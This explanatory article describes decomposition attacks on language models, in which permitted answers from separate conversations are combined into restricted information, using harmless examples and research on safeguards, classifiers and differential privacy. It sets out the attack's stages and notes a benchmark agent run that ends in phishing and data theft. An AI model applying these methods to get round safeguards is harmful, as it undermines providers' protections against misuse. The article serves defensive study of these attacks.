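# Decomposition attacks: how restricted information can be assembled from a language model's separate answers

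## How language models withhold information and how they solve problems in steps

In a decomposition attack, someone gets restricted information from a large language model by asking several questions it will answer and combining the answers elsewhere. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write one word or word fragment at a time. The companies that run these models want them to teach chemistry and repair software, but not to help anyone make a weapon or break into a power station. Much of the knowledge needed for the good uses also serves the bad ones.

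AI companies use more than one safeguard to withhold information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen its traffic, and offline work to detect and disrupt misuse. These layers base their decisions on different information, and decomposition attacks depend on that difference.

### Refusal training

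After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further on how to behave, including which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to either comply in full or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. The model can judge that intent only from the prompt and whatever came earlier in the same conversation.

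This works well when the prompt reveals the purpose, but badly for dual-use information, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. For example, a friend who waters a family's plants needs to know their holiday dates, but a burglar could use them too. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to light a firework. That person may be preparing a display or a school project, or may want to build explosives. The question is worded the same way in each case, so a model that can only answer fully or refuse will either help people who want to build explosives or turn away people with harmless purposes.

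For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training method called safe-completion. It penalises any response that breaks the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining responses for being helpful. The training now judges the answer instead of the question. Given a detailed version of the fireworks question, OpenAI's older o3 model treated the request as innocent and complied in full, while GPT-5 declined to give specifics and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. OpenAI also found that when the newer models gave unsafe answers, those answers were less severe. This is an improvement for dual-use questions. But the training still judges individual responses, and it rewards helpful answers to narrow, harmless questions.

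OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, reports how Astra handled biology requests without the surrounding filters. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use requests, and it answered 97.8% of benign requests without needlessly refusing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The two tests used different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't show that either is wrong. It probably reflects how much the results depend on which requests the tester thinks a model should refuse.

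### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the model's answer, often while the model is still producing it. Because the filter is separate, it can catch a harmful answer that the model's own training failed to prevent. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

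Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its filters constitutional classifiers, after the written rules it uses to generate their training examples. The first version checked inputs and outputs separately and, by Anthropic's figures, cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But it could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a single classifier that fixes this by checking the question and answer together. Human testers who attacked this version succeeded less than half as often as before.

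The improved classifier needed 50% more computation, so Anthropic added a first check that needs less. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic using the numerical states that the model already computes as it writes. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the classifier. In a month of use on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the finished system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates that it added roughly 1% more computation. The low refusal rate matters as much as the catch rate, because operators will soon turn off a filter that keeps frustrating ordinary users.

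OpenAI's filters for Astra work similarly. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model works out where the generated response falls in a list of threats, and the system blocks high-risk responses. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal states and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs.

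A filter can evaluate a response in the context of the full conversation, as do the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the conference paper on Anthropic's system. Such a filter has only the conversation as input, so if the user's purpose doesn't appear there, it can use only the subject matter and the level of detail.

### Action against accounts

The remaining layer concerns the customer and can work more slowly. OpenAI's notes on content moderation explain that automated systems flag suspicious activity, other people send in reports, and staff review some of the flagged material. Reviewers can draw on more evidence than a filter normally gets. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes reviewers who consider the flagged content, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time.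 The company says this is because a message may seem harmless by itself when a long conversation, or several conversations, would suggest something worse.

The possible responses range from closer monitoring to a ban. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the same person from opening new ones. As an intermediate measure, the company can make Astra's refusal boundary stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, because the model's training made that boundary adjustable (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). An ordinary user and a flagged one can therefore ask the same dual-use question and get different answers. Vetted researchers can get more help than either, through programmes that check who they are and what they are working on.

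OpenAI concedes in the Astra card that enforcement by account is imprecise in a dual-use field, because some of the activity it flags will be valuable defensive work. Enforcement also depends on knowing which user sent each request. When a business builds its own product on OpenAI's models, requests from many end users may come through one customer account, and OpenAI can tell those users apart only if the business passes along an identifier for each.

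### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do what these safeguards exist to prevent. OpenAI uses the term for adversarial prompts that aim to get past refusal training and draw out harmful help. Anthropic uses it more broadly for techniques that get past safety guardrails. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, extend the idea to agents, which are models that can plan, use tools and act over many steps. They count a planted instruction as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy and brings about something prohibited, so steering the agent towards a different permitted task does not qualify. Under all three definitions, a jailbreak succeeds when the system does something its rules forbid.

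In a single-turn jailbreak, the user tries to do this with one prompt. A turn is one message and the reply to it, so in a single-turn exchange the model has no earlier conversation to draw on. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, reserve "multi-turn" for exchanges in which the model's behaviour depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones. They explicitly exclude independent prompts that happen to share a topic. By that definition, a person who asks five related questions in five fresh conversations has had five single-turn exchanges.

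Developers have mostly tested their models against jailbreaks, particularly universal ones, which work on many different forbidden requests without redesign. The defences have improved a good deal. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in its newer system. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how hard it is to make a model give an answer that the policy forbids.

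### Solving a problem in parts

Language models do better on many problems when they work in steps, and developers have used this to make much of their recent progress.

The simplest form of step-by-step problem solving is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Suppose a train leaves at 9:40, the journey takes two hours and thirty-five minutes, and the train loses twenty minutes on the way. Instead of producing the arrival time in one go, a model that works in steps first writes 12:15, then adds the delay and gets 12:35. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of this kind before they reply, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. During training, the models learn to refine their approach, try other strategies and recognise mistakes.

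A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so it does very little for an immediate answer to a hard question. Writing out the steps helps because the model does more computation before it answers, and because it can use each written result in the next step.

Question decomposition takes the same idea further by replacing one long train of thought with separate sub-questions, each of which can go to the model as its own request. Programmers often arrange this as a pipeline, in which one request to a model produces the plan, others answer the parts, and a last one writes up the result. Agents routinely do something similar. Mia and colleagues describe how an agent interprets the user's objective, breaks it into subtasks, retrieves information, uses tools and bases its next steps on the results. When OpenAI tested Astra against a browser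 and an operating system, it let the model use up to 64 subagents, which can each take a share of the work.

Take a school that wants to know how large a rainwater tank its vegetable garden needs to get through a dry summer. The garden has 40 square metres of beds, and a shed roof of 60 square metres will collect the rain. The planning request turns this into four sub-questions:

- How much water does a square metre of vegetables need per week in summer?
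- How long is the longest dry spell in an ordinary summer in this town?
- What share of the rain that falls on a metal roof can a gutter deliver to a tank?
- How much rain does the town get in spring?

Each reply may run to several paragraphs about soil types, climate records or gutter design. An extraction step keeps only the facts relevant to the tank. Suppose it returns 25 litres per week, five weeks, 80% and 150 millimetres. The summarising step combines them. The beds need 1,000 litres a week, so five dry weeks require 5,000 litres. Each millimetre of rain puts one litre on each square metre of roof, and 80% of that reaches the tank, which comes to 48 litres from the whole roof. Filling the tank therefore takes about 104 millimetres of rain, less than the 150 that fall in spring. The school should buy a 5,000-litre tank and connect it before spring.

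That recommendation first appears in the summarising step, not in any of the four replies. The step combines information that a gardener, a meteorologist and a roofer could each have supplied without knowing what the others had been asked. The request about dry spells, for example, does not need to mention a garden.

Splitting the question improves the answer for three reasons. Probably nobody has written about this school's tank, but many people have written about how much water vegetables need, so each part is closer to the model's training data than the whole question is. The parts are also easier to check. If the rainfall figure looks wrong, the school can look it up or repeat only that request. Each part can also go to whatever handles it best, such as a weather database, a calculator or a more capable model.

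Splitting a problem into steps can also let errors accumulate. If each of the four answers is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the result needs all of them, the result is right only about 81% of the time. Li and colleagues list cumulative errors among the persistent difficulties of long exchanges for much the same reason. Splitting helps when the parts are much easier than the whole, or when somebody checks them along the way.

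The planning, answering, extraction and summarising would work the same way if the question about the water tank were replaced with one the model would refuse, provided the model would answer each part. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) likens the attacker to an ordinary problem-solving agent that gets the pieces from a more knowledgeable model. OpenAI's own analysis of cyber threats to Astra allows for users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. If another model does the planning and summarising, Astra never receives the question it would have refused.

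## What a decomposition attack is and how it differs from a jailbreak

The simplest decomposition attack needs only two questions. Suppose a firm has told its staff that a new office will open in one of four towns. The firm's internal assistant, a language model with access to the plans, must not reveal which one. It may answer practical questions about the site, because the people who arrange insurance and travel need the answers.

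| Town | On the coast | Rail link |
|---|---|---|
| Saltmere | yes | yes |
| Gullhaven | yes | no |
| Oakford | no | yes |
| Thornwick | no | no |

One employee wants to know which town the site is in. She asks whether the site is on the coast, and the assistant says yes, which leaves Saltmere and Gullhaven. In a new conversation, she asks whether the site has a rail link, and the assistant again says yes. That answer alone leaves Saltmere and Oakford, but only Saltmere fits both answers. She identified the town herself by checking the two answers against a map, and the assistant never named it.

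### The conditions

Asking several related questions is not enough to make an attack. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, count a task only if it meets these conditions:

- The protected model, meaning the capable and safeguarded model that the attacker questions, refuses the whole request.
- The attacker's own model cannot complete the task without the protected model's help.
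- The attacker's model can split the task into two or more requests, and the protected model should allow each of them when it sees that request alone, with no earlier conversation and an unremarkable account.
- No single answer completes the task, but the answers together do.

The employee's questions meet all four conditions, if her map and a one-in-four guess count as the attacker's own model. Small changes to the story would break one or another of them. If the assistant named the town to anyone who asked, there would be no safeguard to get round. If the local paper had already printed the name, she could have found it without the assistant. If the firm had also told the assistant not to discuss railways, an ordinary filter could have blocked that question. And if Saltmere were the only coastal town on the list, asking about the coast would amount to asking for the name.

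So whether a question is harmless depends partly on what the asker already knows. A colleague who has heard that the office will be by the sea needs only the answer about trains, and the assistant cannot tell that he has heard it.

Sun and colleagues also tested how many tasks meet their conditions. They created 500 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose, used nine to develop the procedure and tested the other 491. A task could qualify only if two commercial models both refused the whole task and the attacker's model, a version of Qwen3.5 that no longer refuses requests, failed at it. The attacker's model then had to write one request for each component of the program, and the researchers sent each request once, by itself, to the protected service. Every component that came back had to pass its own tests, and the assembled program had to pass a test of the whole. Of the 491 tasks,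 262 qualified. The rest failed only because a component or the finished program did not work.

This procedure leaves some doubt about whether each part was permissible. The definition refers to requests that the service should allow, but the test records the requests it answered, and a service with poor filters will answer some that it should refuse.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, set almost the same conditions for a collection of test tasks for agents but checked the parts differently. They showed each part, without the rest of its task, to three guard models, a type of filter. Each guard model labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and human labels on a sample of 150 parts agreed with the guard models 95% to 99% of the time. To check that the attacker needed help, they gave all 253 whole tasks to a weak model without refusal behaviour, which refused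 none of them but also completed none.

### Where the idea came from

For language models, the idea goes back to *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which described "mosaic prompts". A user asks for permitted pieces in separate conversations, then joins them into something the provider would have blocked. The paper treats a forbidden text as a set of pieces plus a structure that determines how they fit together. A filter can check each piece that passes through it, but it has no access to the structure or the other pieces. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots together poison a person by each doing something that seems innocent to them.

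The 2023 paper also sets out an important limit. A useful model has to be able to print every letter in a forbidden text, but this doesn't help an attacker, who would already need to know the text to ask for the right letters in the right order. A decomposition attack works only for a user who lacks the pieces but knows how to ask for them and how they fit together. Anybody can do this in the example of the four towns, where the user only has to cross names off a list, but knowing what to ask is a large part of the expertise needed for a hard technical problem.

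Language models can supply some of that expertise. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that a user might even get the structure from the model itself. *PANDORA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as exploiting the multi-step reasoning of language models, although it calls the method a jailbreak. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues had a second model carry out the whole procedure, which they called a decomposition attack.

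### The four stages

The second model, the assembling model, belongs to the attacker and is usually weaker than the protected model. It does every step of the attack except answering the sub-questions.

The assembling model starts with the forbidden question and some examples of how to split a question up. It then writes a set number of sub-questions whose answers would help answer the forbidden one. Each sub-question has to make sense on its own, unlike "And does it have one?", because the protected model receives it in a new conversation without the others.

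Glukhov and colleagues run this stage in rounds. The assembling model records the sub-questions and their answers and reads them before it writes the next batch, so later questions can depend on earlier answers. Once the employee knows that the site is coastal, she only needs to ask about something that distinguishes Saltmere from Gullhaven. With sixteen possible towns, she would need four yes-or-no questions if each answer halved the number left.

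The answering stage is the only one that involves the protected model and the only one at which the provider's filters can act. It supplies the knowledge that the attacker lacks. If a filter blocks a reply, the assembling model adds nothing to its notes for that question and continues with the others. A refusal therefore deprives the attacker of one piece of information, which may or may not matter.

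**Extraction** works as it did in the example of the school's water tank. If the firm's assistant writes several paragraphs on season-ticket loans and parking, with only half a sentence about trains, the assembling model keeps only "has a rail link".

When the assembling model extracts notes from a reply, it is given the forbidden question as well as the sub-question, so it can pick up useful facts that the sub-question didn't ask for. For example, a reply about trains might mention a shuttle bus along the seafront, which also answers the question about the coast. Extraction also keeps the notes short. That probably matters more for a weak model than for a strong one, since a weak model is more likely to overlook one relevant clause in six long replies. But the last stage works only from the notes, so anything that extraction misses is lost.

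In the summarising step, the assembling model receives the forbidden question again, together with the notes, and writes the final answer. "Saltmere" therefore first appears on the attacker's own system, where the provider has no filter. This step is trivial for the four towns, but for a program or a laboratory procedure the model has to detect when two parts don't fit together and fill small gaps. If it can't, the attacker has correct separate answers but no usable result.

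### Two kinds of adversary

The protected model never writes the forbidden answer, so a test that looks for forbidden answers will miss the attack. Glukhov and colleagues address this by defining two kinds of attacker with different criteria for success.

A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. For every input q there is a set T(q) of outputs that the model must not give. If the model replies with a, the attacker's score is:

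s(q, a) = 1 if a is in T(q), and 0 otherwise.

The model is secure if the score is 0 for every possible input and output. The definition assumes that the attacker and the provider both know what T(q) contains, so either can check a reply against it. For the firm's assistant, T(q) would contain every reply that reveals the town by name. Both replies to the employee score 0, so the assistant has behaved perfectly by this measure, even though the employee now knows where the office is moving.

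An inferential adversary wants to learn something. Here q is the forbidden question itself, which the protected model may never receive, and A(q) is the set of answers that the attacker must not come to know. H is the record of all the exchanges so far. Write p(a | q) for how strongly the attacker believed answer a before the exchanges, and p(a | H, q) for how strongly they believe it afterwards. The score is:

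s(q, H) = Σ p(a | H, q) × log [ p(a | H, q) / p(a | q) ], summed over the answers a in A(q).

The score compares the attacker's beliefs before and after the model's replies, giving more weight to the possible answers that the attacker ends up finding likely. The employee began with a one-in-four chance of being right. The reply about the coast raised it to one in two, and the reply about trains made her certain. Her score starts at 0 and rises with each reply, although no reply is a breach on its own.

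The sum covers only the answers that the attacker must not learn. If the assistant had been wrong about the trains, the employee would have wrongly become sure of Gullhaven, and her score would have been 0. A general measure of how much her beliefs changed would have counted this as a serious leak, even though the provider has no reason to mind an attacker who is sure of a false answer.

The two scores can also disagree in the other direction. Researchers have often counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply opens with an agreeable phrase, or if another model rates it as harmful enough, but a useless reply can meet either criterion. For example, if an assistant says "Certainly, here is where the office will be" and then makes up a town, the jailbreak counts as successful under the first criterion even though the user has learned nothing.

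### How jailbreaks differ

With any of the usual jailbreaks, the employee would have tried to get the assistant to write "Saltmere". In a single-turn jailbreak, she would disguise the question within one prompt. With a split-up prompt, she would break the suspicious words into fragments and have the model reassemble them before answering. This hides the question from an input filter, but the reply still contains the town's name. In an escalating conversation, she would start with innocent talk about office moves and work towards the name over many turns.

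The firm could catch all three with an output filter that looks for the names of four towns. Glukhov and colleagues argue more generally that filtering outputs could greatly limit split-up prompts and escalating conversations, because both methods still rely on the protected model to produce a forbidden output. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction, since in a decomposition attack no individual answer has to be one that the provider prohibits.

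Output filters do not solve the problem of jailbreaks. Dangerous chemistry is harder to recognise than a list of four names, and people who test real filters sometimes get harmful answers past them. But in those cases the filter checked the harmful answer and missed it, so a better filter might catch it. By contrast, the filter on the firm's assistant was checking "yes, there is a rail link". It could have stopped the employee only by blocking that answer for everyone else too, including the people who book the travel.

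An escalating conversation and a decomposition attack can look alike because both consist of a series of mild questions. They differ in where the forbidden answer first appears. An escalating conversation is a jailbreak if the model's last reply contains the answer, however gentle the approach. In a decomposition attack, the user works out the answer from several replies, none of which contains it, even if all the questions came in one conversation.

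Mia and colleagues don't make this distinction in their survey, where they class methods that split up a harmful task as jailbreaks of a model's planning and reasoning. But an attack that met all of Sun's conditions would not fit their definition of a jailbreak, because the protected model would do nothing prohibited. The label fits some methods in that class better, because they end with the model reconstructing the harmful request. When a company reports that its model resists jailbreaks, it is therefore worth checking whether the tests included attacks made up entirely of permitted answers.

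### Cases at the edge of the definition

A student on a work placement at the firm is writing a guide for new staff. She asks the assistant whether the site is on the coast and whether it has a rail link, in exactly the words the employee used. Sun and colleagues call a request like hers a matched control, or matched benign request, because an ordinary user wants the same piece of information that an attacker needs. In their model, a request is part of an attack if its answer reaches whoever holds the other answers that complete the task, regardless of what the request itself says.

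That works well if the student asks about trains and a different person asks about the coast, but less well if she asks both questions, looks at her notes and realises that the office must be going to Saltmere. Sun's model excludes this possibility by assuming that ordinary users never collect all the pieces of a protected task. The assumption is reasonable for a program with five unusual components, but much less so for two everyday questions about an office. The inferential score is the same for the student and the employee, because its formula includes beliefs but not motives. It seems sensible to keep the word "attack" for people who are after the secret, as long as it's clear that others can learn it too.

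An attacker can give an agent instructions instead of questions. Kothamasu and colleagues built tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, messaging systems and shared files, and split each task into six subtasks on average. They cleared the conversation after every subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time. The agent kept no memory of earlier subtasks, but its changes to files and database rows remained.

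Here the environment replaces the notes and much of the summarising step, because each subtask builds on what the earlier ones left behind. The conditions carry over easily, but the inferential score does not, since this attacker wants something done and may have nothing to learn. Kothamasu and colleagues instead check the state of the systems afterwards, for example whether a particular row exists or a file has reached a particular place. Success is yes or no, as it is for a security adversary, but it depends on the state of the systems after the whole sequence rather than on any one output. Sun's attackers similarly want a working program. So the inferential adversary explains why the attack succeeds without a forbidden answer, but it doesn't provide a score that fits every version of the attack.

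The subtasks can also go to different agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that sends each request to a separate helper. No helper's record reveals the aim, but the coordinator's record contains every request, so it is the natural one to monitor. A provider can monitor that record only if it runs the coordinator. If the attacker's own model sends the requests and assembles the answers, the provider has only the helpers' records.

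Pramod and colleagues also define the attack more loosely than Sun and colleagues do. Their definition requires that the requests together accomplish a harmful aim that no single request accomplishes alone. They contrast this with direct harm, where one message is enough. Their definition therefore includes attacks in which a request falls well short of the whole aim but still deserves a refusal.

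An example run from Pramod and colleagues shows the difference between their definition and Sun's test. The run has 72 messages and ends with the theft of a company's data. The agent commits to the theft at message 67, but it has already committed to sending a phishing email at message 25. The email does not accomplish the theft, so the run meets their definition. A safeguard that checked each request alone could still have stopped the run at the email, so the run would fail Sun's test. Pramod and colleagues expect this, and mark the first harmful act in each run separately from the final one. The difference matters when comparing results, because an attack is easier for a monitor to detect when some of its parts look harmful by themselves.

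A part can also become forbidden when someone fills in the details. Kothamasu and colleagues began with a catalogue of several hundred neutral operations, such as adding rows to a database. When they filled in the particulars, one of these became an instruction to add a backdated row to an audit log, which a safety filter readily refuses. Neither the operation nor the name of the log would have justified a refusal on its own. A general description of a step can look harmless when the actual request does not, so a researcher who wants to know whether the parts are permissible has to test the exact requests that the protected model will receive.

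If one part of the task is still forbidden after the attacker has split it up, the attacker has to jailbreak the protected model for that part, do it by hand, or find another model that will do it. Using a jailbreak makes the attack a mix of decomposition and jailbreaking, and an output filter then has at least one chance to catch it.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who split a task between two models. Many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. The attacker gives the hard parts to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which has good safeguards, and the easy parts to a weaker model that won't refuse them. In one experiment, the frontier model wrote a secure program and the weaker model then added a security flaw. The two models together succeeded far more often than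 either did alone.

In Jones and colleagues' formal version of the attack, the attacker has a set of models and a limited number of turns. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt based on all the outputs so far. The attacker wins if any output passes a yes-or-no test for the harmful result, whichever model wrote it. In these attacks, the weak model produces the forbidden output, so the frontier model's provider never sees it. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned frontier model can enable harm without producing anything malicious.

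Some of the attacks by Jones and colleagues fit Sun's definition only loosely. The experiment with the flawed program needs only one request to the frontier model, while Sun's definition requires at least two. In another attack, the weak model generated harmless problems related to the forbidden one, had the frontier model solve them, and used the solutions as worked examples. These solutions help the weak model produce the forbidden answer but are not parts of it, so they suffice only in combination with abilities the weak model already has. The provider is in much the same position either way, because it has given a permissible answer that somebody else turned into a forbidden one. But a researcher can check whether an attack meets Sun's stricter definition, because it names the pieces that the attacker must obtain.

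Both definitions need an attacker with limited abilities because, as Jones and colleagues point out, someone who can already produce the harmful result can "misuse" any model by having it copy the result out. If the employee had seen the plans, she could have typed "Saltmere" and told the assistant to repeat it, and the firm would have learned nothing about the assistant's safety. Jones and colleagues think the limit is realistic when an attack is automated, so that a person has to fix the strategy in advance and can't step in to help, or when models outperform people at the task. In either case, the limit depends on what attackers can do without the protected model, which changes as weaker models improve. A task that needs a protected model's answers this year may no longer fit the definition next year because a freely available model can do all of it.

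## Why judging each answer alone is not enough

The firm's assistant gave two true answers that its rules allowed, and the employee still worked out the town. A stateless safeguard, which judges each request by itself, can fail in this way whenever four things are true:

1. Restricted knowledge is made of parts.
2. Many of those parts are dual-use, and innocent people ask for them.
3. A stateless safeguard sees one part at a time.
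4. Combining the parts takes less knowledge than supplying them.

A safeguard can therefore classify every answer correctly and still let someone assemble the restricted information. The argument needs all four premises. If nobody asked for the parts for innocent reasons, the provider could refuse those requests too. If the safeguard checked the parts together, it might detect what they add up to. If combining the parts took as much knowledge as supplying them, only people who already knew the restricted information could assemble it.

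Glukhov and colleagues described a forbidden text as pieces plus a structure. They were relying on the principle of compositionality, the old idea in the study of language that the meaning of a complex expression is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

However good its judgement, a stateless safeguard cannot distinguish between people who send it the same request. Suppose the employee and the person who books the firm's travel ask about the rail link in the same words. The safeguard receives the same text both times, so it has to make the same decision, or refuse both people with the same probability if its decisions are partly random. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that better classification of the current request cannot resolve the ambiguity.

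### How two averages reveal a salary

People who ran databases faced this problem long before language models existed. They wanted to publish facts about groups without exposing any one person, and an obvious first step was to check each answer separately.

Suppose the firm lets its managers ask for the average salary of any group of ten or more people. One department has 20 people, who earn £36,000 on average. The 19 people other than Dana, the head of the department, average £34,500. Both groups are large enough, so the system gives both figures. But the 20 salaries add up to £720,000 and the 19 add up to £655,500, so Dana earns the remaining £64,500. In general, if n people average A, and the same group without one person averages B, that person earns nA − (n − 1)B. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) makes the same point about any rule that only requires large groups.

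A firm can reveal a salary this way without anyone planning it. Suppose it publishes a department's average salary every month, and the only change in March is that one person joins. Anyone who knows the headcount can calculate the total salaries for February and March, then subtract one from the other to get the newcomer's salary. Researchers call this a differencing attack. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list from a project that develops privacy software, includes a 2013 example that used the Israeli census.

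A higher minimum group size would not have protected Dana for long. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes trackers, which are sequences of queries whose answers together expose a small group or a single person. Researchers have shown that an attacker can build a tracker for any group with little computing power.

Another remedy, called query auditing, is to judge each question together with earlier ones and refuse it if the combined answers would expose someone. The salary system would then have given the first average and refused the second. But auditing takes too much computation in general. According to *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019), detecting maliciously designed queries is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

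Two people can also divide the questions between them. If one manager asks for the average with Dana and a friend asks for the average without her, neither person's history contains anything to refuse. *The future of statistical disclosure control* counts such collusion among the main problems with restricting queries. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) treats colluding analysts as a single analyst. This is the right way to work out how much they can learn, but a working system can do it only if it knows which analysts are colluding.

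*Formal approaches to information hiding* points out that even a refusal can reveal information. Suppose a manager asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cal, and the system says £60,000. The manager then asks for the highest salary between Ann and Ben. If the answer is also £60,000, the system can give it without revealing which of them earns it. If the answer is lower, it would show that Cal earns £60,000, so the system refuses. But a manager who knows this rule can work out Cal's salary from the refusal.

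### Records without names

Removing names from records fails to anonymize them for a related reason. In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records that a Massachusetts state agency had released without names. She found the governor's records by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode to the public voter list, though none of these details identified him on its own.

A rough calculation shows why so few details are enough. A town might have 15,000 women whose dates of birth are spread evenly over 80 years. That period contains about 29,200 dates, roughly two for each woman, so about 60% of the women have a date of birth that no other woman in town shares. Anyone who knows one of these women's date of birth can find her hospital record, even if the hospital has removed her name.

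Computer scientists responded with k-anonymity. The data holder blurs details, for example by replacing a date of birth with a decade, until every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. This makes matching harder, but the data holder still has to decide which details outsiders could look up and can't check what those outsiders already know. The firm's assistant had the same difficulty with the colleague who had heard the office would be by the sea.

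### What differential privacy changed

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) state as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting what all the answers together can reveal about a person, without trying to sort safe questions from unsafe ones.

The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A method A of answering questions, which has to include some randomness, is differentially private if for every set S of possible outputs:

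Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε limits how much one person's record can affect an answer. If ε is 0.1, any result is at most about 11% more likely with Dana's record in the database than without it, so an observer can learn very little about her from the result. The values of ε add up over several answers. Ten answers at 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1, so a given set of results could be up to about 2.7 times as likely with her record as without it. The data holder therefore sets a limit on the total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stops answering once it is used up.

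For salaries, the usual method is to add random noise to each total. Suppose the firm treats any salary above £100,000 as £100,000 and uses an ε of 1 for each answer. The noise then has an average size of £100,000. A manager who subtracts one noisy total from the other learns almost nothing about Dana's £64,500, because the error is usually larger than her salary. The noise also shifts the average for her 20-person department by about £5,000, which makes that average nearly useless. But for a company of 2,000 people, the noise shifts the average by only about £50.

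This also deals with collusion, as long as everyone draws on the same budget. The limit applies to all the answers combined, so it doesn't matter which manager asked for which total or what they knew beforehand.

The provider of a language model can't simply copy differential privacy, which hides whatever depends on one person's record and leaves general facts intact. Much restricted knowledge is itself general. Removing a person's record from a database doesn't change how a chemical reaction works, for example. Innocent users also need exact answers, and their questions would quickly use up a shared budget. Glukhov and colleagues adapted the central idea in 2024 by limiting the expected leak from all of a model's answers together, and they proved that such a limit makes the model less useful.

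### Objections to the premises

One objection is that the parts may already be on the web. If so, attackers learn nothing from the protected model that they couldn't have found elsewhere, although the same is often true of the answer it refused to give. Public availability affects how much harm the leak does, but not whether the safeguard works, since a provider that blocks the whole answer presumably thinks blocking it is useful.

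Publicly available information also varies in how easy it is to find and use. A person who searches the web has to know what to look for, judge which pages are reliable and adapt what they find, while a model can do all of this in one reply. Measuring how much this helps requires experiments that compare the model with a search engine. The 2024 experiments by Glukhov and colleagues compared an attacker's answers before and after it questioned the protected model. The attacker was another language model working from its own knowledge, so the results don't show how much the protected model added to what a search could have found.

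Models and filters also refuse some of the parts. Glukhov and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that the safety filter Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe, then used the same filter to check every sub-question and reply. An attack typically took six exchanges, and the filter raised between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attack on average, depending on the subject and the assembling model. Even at the highest rate, it let through about 94% of the exchanges.

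A provider could make the filter stricter, but it would then block some innocent users' requests too. Sun and colleagues built a test set of 91 forbidden programming tasks that together need 365 pieces of functionality, about four per task. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, about 31 per piece. These requests show that people can have innocent reasons to ask for the pieces, but not how often real users ask for them innocently.

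Sun and colleagues assume that a provider will accept refusing at most 1% of these matched benign requests. If the filter can't tell the attacker's requests from the benign ones, it will refuse about 1% of the attacker's requests too. An attacker who needs four pieces will then get all of them about 96% of the time, if the refusals are independent. To stop half of such attacks, the filter would have to refuse about 16% of the benign requests. That calculation also assumes that the attacker gives up after one refusal.

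The claim that combining answers takes less knowledge than supplying them is the least secure of the four. It holds for the salaries, where a manager needs only subtraction to learn something the payroll office tried to protect. It also holds for all 91 tasks that Sun and colleagues used, but only because they selected for it. They included a task only if the attacker's model failed at it alone but could split it into requests whose combined answers completed it. The tasks therefore show that such cases exist but don't show how common they are.

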